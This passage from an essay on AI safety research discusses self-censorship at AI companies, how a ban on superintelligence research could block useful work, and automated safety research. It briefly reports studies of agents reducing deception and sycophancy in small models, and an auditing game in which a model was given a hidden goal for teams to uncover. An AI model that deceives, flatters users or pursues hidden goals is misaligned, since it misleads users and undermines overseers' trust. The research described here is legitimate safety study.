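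Safety research inside companies offers a closer parallel. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers there before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look. Employees who expected a refusal wondered why they should spend time on a project at all. This is one anonymous account, but it matches what Kempner heard. If it is typical, a company rarely has to forbid a study, because researchers drop the idea first.

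A prohibition can also block useful research, as it did for Kempner's alcohol researchers, who wanted to run trials that might have helped patients. A ban on superintelligence research could do the same, depending on which work it forbids. Forecasting new abilities ranked first in the expert survey, but one respondent worried that the same research would help developers build more capable AI. A law against trying to build superintelligence would still allow such forecasting, but a law against any research that makes superintelligence easier to build might not. Supporters of a ban can reply that avoiding extinction is worth losing some useful studies. Opponents doubt that a ban would hold in every country and fear that it would stop the most careful developers first.

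### When research labour becomes cheap

Before 2015 a safety project needed somebody to pay a researcher's salary. AI agents can now do part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

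All ten failures were measurable. An agent working on such a problem can try a change, check the score and try again, at any hour and at little cost. The theoretical off-switch project from 2005 would have spent most of its $200,000 a year on salaries. It might now cost much less, but there would be no obvious way to score its results.

Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points for 92 pairs:

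- √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.052

The best model therefore scored only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it, so general progress in AI had not fixed the problem.

A donor could soon receive far more proposals than people can read and have no reliable model to sort them. Closer agreement with experts would improve a model only up to a point, because one that matched them perfectly would also share their blind spots, including any that Ahmed and colleagues have correctly identified.

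Cheap AI labour should help most with questions whose answers can be scored, and some of the three lists of missing research contain more of these than others. A company that wants better defences can count successful attacks and measure how much the defences slow its product, so it can give the problem to a thousand agents immediately. To learn whether an explanation helped somebody appeal against a refused loan, a researcher has to find applicants and wait for the appeals. Researchers also can't write a test in advance for a danger they don't expect.

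Researchers can sometimes create a score where none exists. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this by giving a model a hidden goal and asking teams to find it. Because they knew the goal, they could check the teams' answers. AI agents could practise on thousands of such puzzles. But people would have to think of each hidden goal first, or ask a model to, and the agents might become very good at finding that sort of danger while still missing others.
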